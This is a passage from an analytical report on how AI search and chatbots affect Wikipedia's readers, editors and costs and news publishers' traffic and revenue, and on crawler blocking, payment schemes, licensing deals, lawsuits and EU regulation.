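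The choice of comparison language probably matters more. The August paper includes a separate comparison with Japanese, which stops in July 2024 because Google launched overviews in Japan the next month. It gives a fall of 16.5%, and the average monthly search visits per article show where that comes from:

| | December 2023 – April 2024 | May – July 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English article | 5,836 | 4,947 | −15.2% |
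| Japanese article | 926 | 941 | +1.5% |

Nearly all of the 16.5% is the fall in English traffic, which the method attributes to overviews only because Japanese traffic didn't fall as well. Part of the gap may come from the school calendar, since universities and schools in many English-speaking countries finish for the summer between May and July, while Japanese schools stay open until late July. German and French readers are a better comparison because they share more of that calendar with English readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use the Japanese result only to support the direction of the effect.

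The later figures therefore deserve more weight. They track the traffic most directly at stake for eight months after the launch, and two separate comparisons gave nearly the same result. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to Southern.

The new estimate is still less certain than its precision suggests. Five months of earlier data are too few to show whether English search traffic normally falls relative to German between May and December. The European football championship in Germany and the Olympic Games in Paris could have raised German and French search traffic in the summer of 2024 and made English traffic look weak, although the American election would have had the opposite effect. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did in those months, the estimate would also include any resulting loss of visits as an effect of overviews.

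Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much drift of this kind the result could withstand. The German estimate stays below zero if, without overviews, the gap between the languages would have drifted each month by no more than 40% of its largest monthly movement before the launch. For French the limit is 35%. They call this considerable robustness because the drift can add up over eight months. These limits also mean that a drift equal to the largest one before the launch, repeated every month, could account for the whole effect.

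### Editors and new accounts

A drop in readers does not necessarily reduce the number of editors, at least at first. Henner reports that the number of new Wikimedia accounts fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 a month in 2025. Edits rose 37% over the same period. Wikipedia is also still gaining articles, and more of them reach its highest quality rating.

Henner concludes that a shrinking group of volunteers is doing more and more of the work, citing a more than doubling of edits per new user. But that ratio divides all edits by the number of new accounts, and most edits don't come from people who have just signed up. It would also double if the number of active editors had stayed the same and each had become a little more productive. There is some support for the conclusion elsewhere, since Wikipedia isn't replacing its most active administrators fast enough, according to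 the Foundation's plan.

The fall in new accounts is hard to attribute to AI, because it has averaged about 5% a year since 2016 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The loss of readers doesn't explain much of it either. If new accounts had fallen in line with page views, people would still have created about 289,000 a month in 2025.

Phones may better explain the drop in new accounts. According to Henner, mobile devices' share of Wikimedia's traffic rose from 62% in 2016 to 74% in 2025. If those shares apply to page views, desktop views fell from about 74 billion to about 46 billion, or 38%, almost exactly the same percentage as new accounts. The match could be a coincidence, but editing on a small screen is awkward, and the Foundation has made mobile editing one of its priorities.

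*Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compares articles similar to what ChatGPT would write with articles that are less similar. If people were replacing Wikipedia with ChatGPT, the similar articles should have lost more activity. Among newly created, popular articles, both editing and page views did fall more for the similar ones. However, the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, the similar articles may cover well-known subjects that need fewer changes.

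Older evidence suggests that volunteers respond to audience size. Zhang and Zhu (2011) studied a period when the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia, and found that Chinese-language editors outside the block contributed less after losing many of their readers. AI answers reduce the audience by a few per cent a year rather than overnight, so their effect on today's editors could be much weaker or slower. It would probably show up first among newcomers, who have the least reason to stay.

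### The cost of crawlers

AI companies not only draw readers away from Wikipedia but also send bots that use its servers. Pew counted more than 88 billion bot views of Wikipedia pages in 2025, which is about a third of all views if Henner's total for human readers is right. *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, gives a similar share, 35%, and attributes 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic to bots.

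Bots cost more to serve than people because they request many pages that few people read. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in caches, which can answer requests without involving its main data centre. People mostly want the same popular pages, so the caches handle many of their requests. A crawler collecting text for an AI system works through everything, and its requests for rarely read articles go on to the main data centre. By these figures, a page view from a bot is roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as one from a person, though this is only approximate because bots also collect data by routes that don't count as page views.

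People can also cause traffic that takes a lot of computing to serve. When the Catholic Church announced the election of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, readers rushed to his article while editors kept changing it, and each change made the cached copy out of date. Unlike crawler traffic, such rushes are temporary.

Wikimedia began limiting unauthorised scrapers in spring 2026. The New York Times reports that it can so far stop only about 30% of abusive requests. The newspaper also gives a figure of 1.5 billion requests a day, but it is unclear whether that is the number stopped or the total. The figure is about three times the number of pages people view on Wikipedia in a day, although opening one page can involve several requests.

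### Selling a service instead of the text

Wikipedia's articles, like Stack Overflow's posts, carry a Creative Commons licence, so Wikimedia can't charge AI companies for them. Its four-year-old subsidiary, Wikimedia Enterprise, instead charges companies including Amazon and Microsoft for fast bulk access to its data. The subsidiary earned $8.3 million last year, more than twice as much as the year before.

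Enterprise brings in about 4% of the Foundation's budget of $208.6 million. If donations paid for the whole budget and fell by 8%, in line with page views, the Foundation would lose about $17 million a year, twice what Enterprise brings in. The loss could well be smaller, since people who have given before may give again without seeing a banner.

Henner wants the Foundation to sell more services, such as checking claims for AI companies or rating how reliable they are. An AI company can copy Wikipedia's text, but it can't easily copy the volunteers who argue over sources and correct each other, so services may be better to sell than text. The plan depends on having enough volunteers willing to do unpaid work for a service that Wikimedia sells to Google or Microsoft. Many of them dislike AI, and some have called the idea of adding it to Wikipedia "truly ghastly".

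Blocking scrapers more effectively would also help Enterprise, because companies have less reason to pay while most abusive requests still get through.

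## News publishers' search traffic and revenue

News publishers lose money from falling traffic sooner than Wikipedia does, because many of them sell advertisements that pay only when somebody opens a page. The most quoted measure of the fall in traffic comes from Chartbeat, whose software shows publishers how many people are reading each article. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025.

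### Whose traffic Chartbeat counts

The sample consists of Chartbeat's customers, more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries by Chartbeat's count. Most publish news, but some cover subjects like health or gardening. They pay for analytics, so they are probably better funded than the average website, and very small blogs are unlikely to be among them.

Chartbeat's data have produced several figures for the fall, each for a different group of sites:

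| Period | Sites | Change in Google Search traffic |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | More than 2,500 worldwide | −33% |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | United States only | −38% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | Chartbeat's whole network | −34% |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | Hundreds of publishers | −40% |

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, published the November figures in a report summarised by Tobitt (2026) in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*. Abu-Fadel (2026) gives the July figure in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* and adds that the decline was twice as steep as the year before. If these publishers lost about 20% that year, they now get roughly 48 visits from Google Search for every 100 they got in July 2024.

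November 2024 is a high starting point because Americans elected a president that month. Referrals in November 2025 were only 21% below their May 2023 level, so they must have risen by about 18% before falling. The fall is still larger in the July comparison, which avoids the election.

Small sites seem to have lost the largest share of their search traffic. It fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at sites with more than 100,000. Chartbeat labels these as one-year changes, but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, which got the data directly from Chartbeat, gives the period as two years. The difference between small and large sites may depend partly on when Chartbeat measured their size. If it measured size at the end of the period, a site that shrank from 12,000 page views a day to 8,000 would count as small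 because it had lost readers.

Total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal after a year with so many elections. The drop was small partly because a larger share of page views came from readers clicking from one article to another on the same site, up from 38% to 41%. These clicks are good for advertising but don't bring in more visitors. A site can keep its page views steady for a while with fewer visitors if each one reads more.

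### Similarweb's visits to the biggest sites

Similarweb's estimates look worse, with American traffic to top news sites falling from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to a chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). The chart covers roughly 100 sites, according to *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

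These numbers are most likely average monthly visits per site. They are too small to be combined monthly totals, because the New York Times alone received 406 million visits in July 2026, according to *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026). They are also too small to be combined daily totals, because the 50 biggest sites had 3.1 billion visits that month, or about 100 million a day. A hundred sites averaging 47.6 million visits would total about 4.8 billion a month, which looks a little high next to 3.1 billion for the top 50 but is the right order of magnitude. The fall is 30% whatever the unit, but it is measured from an election month to a quiet August.

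The top-50 series has a similar problem. Visits fell by 37% from their peak of 4.9 billion in July 2024, when Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot Donald Trump. Compared with the 4 billion visits in July 2023, the fall is about 22%. The list also leaves out any site that lost enough visitors to drop out of the top 50.

### What assistants send back

Chatbots account for less than 1% of page views in Chartbeat's network, although page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025. According to Tobitt, AI's average share of visits to the 50 biggest American sites is 0.4%. The highest shares were 1.7% at Reuters and 1.1% at The Hill, while the New York Times had 0.2%.

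Search supplied about 32% of visits to those 50 sites in July 2024 and 30% two years later. Based on total visits, monthly visits from search fell from about 1.6 billion to 0.9 billion, a loss of about 640 million. The 0.4% from AI comes to about 12 million visits, or one for every 50 lost. These figures are rough because the shares are averages that count large and small sites equally. Even if visits from AI tripled every year and search fell no further, making up the loss would take more than three and a half years.

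Rijo (2026) reports in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* that search's share of page views in North America fell from 21% to 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some visits from AI assistants may be hidden in what Chartbeat calls "dark social", meaning visits that arrive without a record of their origin, such as those from emails and messaging apps. Dark social's share of traffic rose from 7% in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. Even if assistants had caused that whole rise, which is very unlikely, it would equal only a third of the fall in search's share.

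Assistants send an average of 4.8 page views to each article on a news site, compared with 10.6 on home and garden sites. This figure counts arrivals per article, not how long anyone stays, so it doesn't establish Chartbeat's conclusion that people who reach news sites from an assistant get their answer and leave. News sites publish many articles, which lowers their average.

### How much AI summaries can explain

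The 40% fall in clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment applies only to searches with an AI Overview. These rose from about 18% of searches in March 2025 to about 42% early in 2026. If the searches that lead to news sites are typical, overviews reduced publishers' Google visits by about 7% at the first date and 17% at the second, compared with having no overviews. The growth in overviews between those dates would then account for a fall in visits of about 10%, a little under a third of the 34% fall that Chartbeat recorded over roughly the same period.

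Publishers may depend more than other sites on searches that show AI overviews. But even if overviews had spread to 70% of the searches that lead to news sites, publishers' search traffic would have fallen by about 22%. The 40% fall in the year to July 2026 would have required overviews on nearly all of these searches, always at the top of the page.

AI as a whole could account for more than this, because the calculation leaves out phones, AI Mode and searches that people now do on ChatGPT instead.

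Search, including Google's Discover feed, supplied 15.5% of traffic to 565 American and British news sites in January 2019 and 19% in July 2025, according to the trade site Search Engine Roundtable. By July 2025, Google had been showing AI Overviews in the United States for 14 months. In North America, search's share of page views was still 21% in the third quarter of 2025, then fell to 16% and 13% in the next two quarters. The timing of this drop fits the spread of AI Overviews to more searches better than it fits their launch.

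Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover*, reports an earlier fall. Define Media Group, which manages search marketing for large American publishers, used Google's own records to count clicks to 64 of them. Search traffic fell by 16% in the second quarter of 2024 and had fallen by 42% by early 2026. Overviews are unlikely to be the main cause of the first drop, because Google launched them halfway through that quarter and showed them on relatively few searches. Over the rest of that year, they reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by only about 5%. A large update to Google's ranking, completed in April 2024, may have contributed more to the drop.

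### Google's rankings, Discover and social media

Google changes its ranking several times a year in what it calls core updates. Digiday's *The anatomy of the publishers' SEO dilemma* (2026) reports that 63% of top American news publishers became less visible in search after the December 2025 update. In Britain, local sites owned by the newspaper group Reach lost most after such changes (Brooker, *Biggest UK local newsbrands*, 2026). An update mostly moves clicks from one site to another, so it can't easily shrink the total across the web, but the sites that gain may not be newspapers. Search visits to the newsletter platform Substack nearly quadrupled in three years, while CNN's fell by 61% in two years.

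Discover, a phone feed of articles that Google picks for each user, is a useful comparison because users don't type queries there for an overview to answer. Page views from Discover fell by 16% in Chartbeat's network in 2025. If the cause also affected search, as a quieter year for news might, it would explain a good part of the 34% fall in search traffic. Google may equally have decided to show less news in Discover, in which case the comparison is of little use for explaining the fall in search.

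The loss of traffic from Facebook had already weakened publishers before AI Overviews existed. Facebook referrals fell by half in a year (Majid, 2024, *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months*). But they rose by 9% in the year to November 2025, and referrals from X rose by 15%, so falling social referrals can't explain why traffic to news sites fell in 2025. Video apps may explain some of the fall, since people who get their news from TikTok have less reason to search for it.

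### Readers who no longer come directly

Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' falling traffic, because visits from people who go straight to a news site or search for it by name had been falling for some time. AI overviews can't take visits from people who type a newspaper's address into the browser. Similarweb's figures support the argument: total visits to the 50 biggest American sites fell by 37%, yet search's share of them barely changed, so visits from everywhere else must have fallen by about 35%.

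According to Define, search traffic to the homepages of 15 large news brands fell by 19% between November 2024 and early 2026, while search traffic to how-to guides, explainers and product reviews fell by 40%. People who reach a homepage through Google have usually searched for the newspaper by name, and the experiment found no detectable effect of overviews on such searches. If the homepage decline reflects a general loss of interest after the election, traffic to the guides, explainers and reviews was about a quarter lower than that loss alone would explain. That gap is a rough estimate of the effect of AI and ranking changes.

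In contrast, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct traffic grew in Chartbeat's network. The two companies measure different sites, and large American brands may have had more habitual readers to lose after 2024. Part of the fall in direct visits could also be a delayed effect of lost search traffic, because people who never find a newspaper through Google may never form the habit of visiting it.

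### From page views to jobs

How much income a publisher loses when search traffic falls depends on how much of its income comes from advertising and how many of its page views come from search. If search traffic falls by 40%, a site that earns all its income from advertising and gets 60% of its page views from Google loses 24% of its income. A newspaper that earns 30% of its income from advertising and gets 12% of its page views from search loses about 1.4%.

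Both figures are invented, and the second is too low in the long run because newspapers also find new subscribers through search. VandeHei (2026) also argues in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* that visitors from search are worth more than those from social media because they are looking for something specific. VandeHei runs the news company Axios, which sells newsletters and events as alternatives to search.

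Business Insider cut about 21% of its staff in 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, said the aim was to "endure extreme traffic drops outside of our control", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Claremont McKenna College. Similarweb estimates that the site's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. The job cuts and lost traffic are well documented, but how much AI contributed is less clear, because that period began before ChatGPT existed and two years before Google launched AI Overviews.

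Ziff Davis, which owns technology and gaming sites, also reported a fall of about 37% in visits from Google's unpaid results (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Executives at USA Today's parent company blame lower search referrals for the site's recent decline (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*). USA Today's visits fell 56%, from 203.5 million in November 2024 to 89.9 million in July 2026. Most large sites lost much less, so something specific to USA Today probably contributed too.

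DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the CMA in 2025 that AI Overviews had reduced click-through rates by up to 89%. That figure is a worst case, not an average, and the company was trying to persuade a regulator to act against Google. A drop that large is possible, because an overview can answer some questions completely. But the experiment, in which the first result lost 48% of its clicks, is a better guide to the effect of overviews on a typical page.

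Job cuts across the industry don't track search traffic closely. Press Gazette's *Top 50 US news websites* lists around 3,400 reported redundancies in its last full-year count, 11% fewer than the year before. Companies may cut staff some time after losing income, and earlier cuts leave them with fewer journalists to dismiss. Redundancies are also a poor measure of the amount of reporting, since a newspaper that stops publishing horoscopes can lose staff without covering less news.

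### Journalism that depends less on search

Breaking news has held up best. At Define's 15 brands, web search traffic to breaking news rose by 2%, while traffic to guides and explainers fell by 40%. AI overviews are less useful for events that have just happened, and readers may want to see who is reporting them. However, most of the growth in breaking news traffic came from Google Discover, where visits rose by 168%. These publishers have replaced traffic from one Google product with traffic from another, and a February 2026 update to Discover cut some of the gains.

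Newspapers that many people pay for may also be better protected. Visits to the New York Times rose by 11% in October 2026, when only 10 of the 50 biggest English-language news sites grew, according to *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026). The Times was already a strong brand before AI answers existed, so its growth doesn't show that a smaller newspaper could do the same by asking readers to subscribe. According to the Reuters Institute's report, lifestyle and utility sites, with their weather forecasts and television listings, were the most likely to lose visitors.

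The institute surveyed 280 media executives from 51 countries, many of whom run newsrooms. On average, they expect search traffic to fall by another 43% within three years. They plan to invest more in investigations, on-the-ground reporting and analysis, and less in general news and evergreen articles. They also plan to put more effort into YouTube and less into Google search. They may not carry out these plans in full, because original reporting costs more per article than the guides it would replace.

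Some publishers have already changed what they sell. SFGate, a free news site in San Francisco, launched a paid app without advertisements as its traffic fell (Tobitt, 2026, *SFGate creates paywalled ad-free app as website traffic tumbles*). Time magazine has begun selling advertisements in versions of its pages written for AI crawlers. Axios tests how often assistants mention its articles, though Abu-Fadel found no agreed method for increasing mentions, which bring in little money if nobody clicks.

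## Payment, blocking and opt-out rules for websites

Time's advertisements for crawlers are an unusual response to lost visits. Most publishers that want something in return from AI companies ask for money or try to block their crawlers. Blocking helps publishers get paid, because few companies will pay for pages they can copy for free.

### What a site can refuse

Site owners' basic tool for keeping crawlers out is robots.txt, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the world's websites, said it had set up new sites, barred all crawlers in robots.txt, and still got detailed answers when it asked the AI search company Perplexity what was on them. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken another firm's traffic for Perplexity's. Several publishers have called robots.txt "unfit for purpose", according to Digiday.

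A website's robots.txt file can still matter in court. European copyright law lets companies copy web pages for AI training unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable form, and Cloudflare (2025) warns crawler operators that preferences in robots.txt can have legal significance.

Cloudflare can also block crawlers, because requests to its customers' sites pass through its network first. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of these sites refuse AI training and fewer than 1% refuse search. Blocking works best against companies that identify their crawlers honestly. An AI agent that uses an ordinary browser for its user is much harder to block, because its visits look like a person's.

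Each use of a page has its own control, and refusing one can cost more than refusing another:

| What the site refuses | How | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Training of OpenAI's models | Bar GPTBot | Nothing in ChatGPT's search answers, where its pages can still appear |
| ChatGPT's search answers | Bar OAI-SearchBot | Links from those answers |
| Training of Google's Gemini models | Bar Google-Extended, a name Google provides for this purpose | Nothing in Google Search, where its listing and ranking stay the same |
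| AI Overviews, before the 2026 controls | Hide preview text, or bar Googlebot | The description under its ordinary listing, or the listing itself |

A website that blocks AI training protects only what it publishes from then on. A model already trained on twenty years of a newspaper's articles keeps whatever it learned from them, so a block is mainly a way for the publisher to bargain over new material.

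### Leaving AI Overviews without leaving Google

Google treats AI Overviews as part of its search engine, so its crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both the overviews and the ordinary results. Publishers that kept their preview text out of the overviews also lost it from their ordinary listings, where it gives people a reason to click. Blocking Googlebot removed a publisher from the results altogether, and search supplies about 30% of visits to the biggest American news sites.

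Cloudflare tried to force Google and others to use separate crawlers for search and AI training. In *Your site, your rules* (1 July 2026), it announced that from 15 September a customer's block on training would also stop any crawler that combined training with search, including Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. It argued that combined crawlers make small sites choose between being used for AI training and being hard to find, and give established search companies an unfair advantage.

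Sites risked vanishing from Google because of a setting they had chosen for another reason. On the day the rule was due to start, Cloudflare instead introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training. It blocks the crawlers that Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI use only for training, but admits the three combined crawlers and uses robots.txt to ask their operators not to train on the pages. Google and Apple honour such requests, and Microsoft is due to support the robots.txt rule in early 2027. Rijo points out that the combined crawlers still collect the pages, so sites have to trust the operators about how they are used. The setting does not affect AI Overviews, which draw on the search index.

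In June 2026, Britain's CMA ordered Google to let publishers in Britain refuse AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover without losing their ranking, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). Publishers must also be able to keep their pages out of fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and Google must credit them with clear links. Google has nine months to comply, until about March 2027, though the CMA expects some important changes sooner. When the order came out, Google was testing the opt-out with a limited number of British sites, and it plans to offer it worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

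MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026) reports that the CMA thinks the opt-out will strengthen publishers in negotiations over payment. That is doubtful for a publisher acting alone. If one newspaper withdraws its guide to pension rules, Google can write the overview from five others. The overview still appears at the top of the page and takes clicks from the newspaper's listing, and the newspaper loses its link in the overview. A publisher with an exclusive story has more bargaining power until other sites rewrite it. Publishers would also have more power if many of them refused together, but competition law may limit coordination between rivals.

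The CMA has also required Google to rank ordinary results objectively and share data with third-party services, according to *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026). The CMA has proposed, but not yet imposed, a further requirement on users' choice of search service. It published the responses to its consultation on 26 October.

### What blocking does to traffic

*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, a December 2025 paper by Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers and Ron Berman of Wharton, compares news publishers that blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt with publishers that did not. Using difference-in-differences, it finds that blocking reduced large publishers' total traffic by 23% and their traffic from human readers by 14%.

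The 14% estimate is hard to explain, because AI assistants supply less than 1% of page views at news sites. Perhaps people see a newspaper's name in an answer and later go to its site directly, so blocking would also reduce direct visits. It seems more likely that part of the estimate reflects which publishers block and when. A publisher may block crawlers because its traffic has begun to fall, and the comparison would then count some of that decline as an effect of blocking.

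A large publisher could better test how blocking AI search crawlers affects its traffic by blocking them from a randomly chosen half of its new articles for a few months and comparing visits to the two halves. The evidence so far gives publishers no reason to expect that blocking will bring readers back, and some reason to fear that they will lose a few.

### Charging by the crawl

Cloudflare's first payment scheme, Pay Per Crawl, began as a private test in July 2025. Publishers could give each crawler free access, charge it or block it. A crawler that requested a page with a price received the rarely used HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". If the AI company operating the crawler agreed to pay, Cloudflare delivered the page, billed the company and passed the money to the publisher.

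Part of the case for charging AI companies was that they sent publishers few visits in return for the pages they copied. According to PPC Land, Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages in July 2025 for every visit it referred to a publisher, and OpenAI's fetched 1,091. These ratios make AI search look worse than it is, because they include training crawls, which never lead to a visit. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the figures, because it sells a service for charging crawlers. Still, no plausible correction would bring Anthropic's ratio close to a fair exchange of copies for visits.

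A year later Cloudflare began replacing the scheme. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an assistant may use a page in thousands of answers after one crawl, or a crawler may fetch it repeatedly for nothing. Its replacement, Pay Per Use, pays when a page contributes to a result. An example with invented prices of one cent per crawl and a tenth of a cent per use shows the difference:

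| | Crawls | Uses in answers | Income per crawl | Income per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to tax deadlines | 1 | 5,000 | $0.01 | $5.00 |
| Old page of match results | 200 | 0 | $2.00 | $0 |

Conroy does not mention that Pay Per Use cannot easily cover training. A charge per crawl can cover a training crawler's requests, but a charge per use depends on tracing answers to their sources, and nobody can trace an answer that a model gives from memory to the pages it trained on. Training made up 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). Under Pay Per Use, sites that want money for training are left with blocking and negotiation.

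### Charging by the use

Cloudflare's first two partners for Pay Per Use pay in different ways. Ceramic.ai, a search company, pays publishers when their pages appear in its results and tells them which queries the pages appeared for. You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them. Both companies are much smaller than Google or OpenAI, and Cloudflare disclosed no prices, according to PPC Land.

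Paying publishers when their pages appear in search results is different from paying them when their pages are cited, though people often describe both as payment per citation. ChatGPT cited only 13% of the web addresses it retrieved in the logs that Amani and colleagues studied. At that rate and the same price per page, a publisher would earn about eight times as much if paid for every page retrieved as if paid only for citations.

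According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), the version that entered testing on 30 September has AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing. A publisher can count crawls in its server records but cannot see how many answers used its page, so it would need an auditor to check the reports.

Charging per page request continues for AI agents through Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway, which is in a closed test (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). OpenAI also pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed, according to Cloudflare's chief executive (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). The hints save everybody money because more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that have not changed.

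They also change what a charge per crawl would reward. If crawlers returned only to changed pages, publishers would lose over half of the crawls they could charge for, and nearly all the rest would be for new or updated pages. Payment would then be tied fairly closely to new work, though trivial edits would also be rewarded. Pay Per Use instead pays for whatever people ask about, however old it is. A popular old recipe could earn more than a month-long investigation of a town council, and a site that rewrote the investigation could collect the payment for it, because copyright does not protect facts.

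Google could probably afford to compensate websites for the visits they lose to AI overviews, but it is harder to judge whether it will, and publishers have no way to make it pay. Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that websites lose about a quarter of a visit per overview. If a visit earns a publisher one cent from advertising, replacing that income would cost a quarter of a cent per overview. If overviews appeared on 41% of Google's 14 billion daily searches, the bill would be about $14 million a day, or $5.2 billion a year, which is about 2% of what Google Search and related products now earn. The one cent is a guess, and the experiment covered only American desktop users, but even a bill three times as large would leave Google with most of its profit.

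### Licensing deals and who gets them

A few large publishers already have contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly as credit for using OpenAI's technology. It reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year, just under 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. These deals pay for a publisher's archive and its new reporting together, so a publisher can keep the fee while employing fewer reporters unless the contract says otherwise. New reporting should matter more at renewal, since the buyer will already have the archive.

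Reddit has more bargaining power than most sites because its users keep adding posts, so any copy soon goes out of date. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, it told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. Reuters put Google's share at about $60 million a year. None of this money goes to the people who write the posts, so it may keep the site running but gives users no new reason to answer questions. Stack Overflow and Wikimedia also sell access to volunteers' work, but they have less bargaining power because the text is freely licensed.

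Google has been slower to pay. In December 2025 it announced a pilot that pays publishers including Der Spiegel, the Guardian and the Washington Post for experiments such as AI-written article summaries on their Google News pages. The pilot does not pay them for the far more common AI summaries in search.

Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI platforms in about a year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. By September 2025, 3.8 million web domains were using Cloudflare's service to refuse AI training. Nearly all of those sites are too small for a contract, because negotiating one would cost more than their pages are worth to an AI company that has millions of others. Sharon Moshavi is president of the International Center for Journalists, which helps small news sites in Africa and elsewhere. In Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare to let customers block AI web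 crawlers*, she complains that bots take reporters' work for free while newsrooms struggle to stay open.

Such sites can join schemes like Ceramic's without negotiating, but they would probably not earn much. At the hypothetical price above, a local newspaper would need 30 million uses a year to pay one reporter $30,000.

### Lawsuits and European inquiries

American publishers have sued under both copyright and competition law. The New York Times filed a copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, arguing that they copied its articles without permission and built products that compete with it. Chegg, a homework-help company, sued Google under competition law in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, did the same that September. They argue that Google uses its dominance in search to make websites supply content for AI Overviews, because the only practical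 way to refuse is to give up their search traffic.

The CMA's order weakens that argument wherever Google offers its new opt-out, but only for the future. It does not restore income that Chegg or Penske had already lost. Damages for that income would go to the companies and their creditors, and the companies would not have to publish anything in return.

Copyright cases over books show how uncertain it is to sue AI companies. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The settlement paid for existing books and gave Anthropic no licence for later ones. Also in June 2025, another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that authors could often win by showing that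 AI output harms the market for their work. Publishers with good evidence of lost readers might therefore do better than novelists, though much of that evidence concerns answers that use retrieved pages and is of little use in judging the effects of training.

The European Commission opened an inquiry in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or letting them refuse. The inquiry also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos for training. CBINEWS suggests that the new opt-out may address part of the complaint but would not settle the question of payment. A month earlier, the Commission opened a separate inquiry into whether Google unfairly demotes news sites that carry commercial partners' content.

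The European Commission's best-known decision on AI search, which has less to do with publishers, came on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The label applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors or elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It must also accept independent audits and give researchers access to data.

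None of this entitles a website to payment. The designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves pages, not the chat itself (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*), so answers based only on training data seem to fall outside it. The designation could still help websites indirectly, because the Act counts media pluralism among the rights that large services must not damage. This gives the Commission grounds to ask how ChatGPT affects news publishers and gives researchers a reason to request the data.

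### The case against closing the web

Publishers argue that AI companies benefit from reporting without sharing its cost, and that the reporting will stop if this continues. AI companies reply that a model learns from pages much as a person does, and that nobody owns the facts in them. Both arguments can be right, since copying may be lawful and still remove the income that pays for reporting.

Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences that Wikipedia and Stack Overflow use, cautiously supported paid crawling in December 2025 but warned that it could block researchers, teachers and libraries, and concentrate power in a few companies. The New York Times has already blocked the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, and the Guardian has limited the Archive's access, partly for fear that AI companies would collect their articles from it.

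Blocking and licence fees could hurt smaller AI developers more than the companies that publishers are angriest with. Google already has an index of the web and OpenAI can afford licences, but a university group that wants to build an open model has neither an index nor the money for licences. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in a single year robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources.

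A site can avoid some of these harms by admitting a library's crawler and charging a commercial one, and Pay Per Crawl already let publishers set terms for each crawler. But site owners have to know who is crawling and care about the difference, and a busy publisher may find it easier to block all crawlers.

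## Accuracy of assistants' answers compared with search

Fewer visits to websites would matter less to the public if assistants gave people better answers than search did. Researchers have measured four things to find out, and an assistant can do well on one and badly on another.

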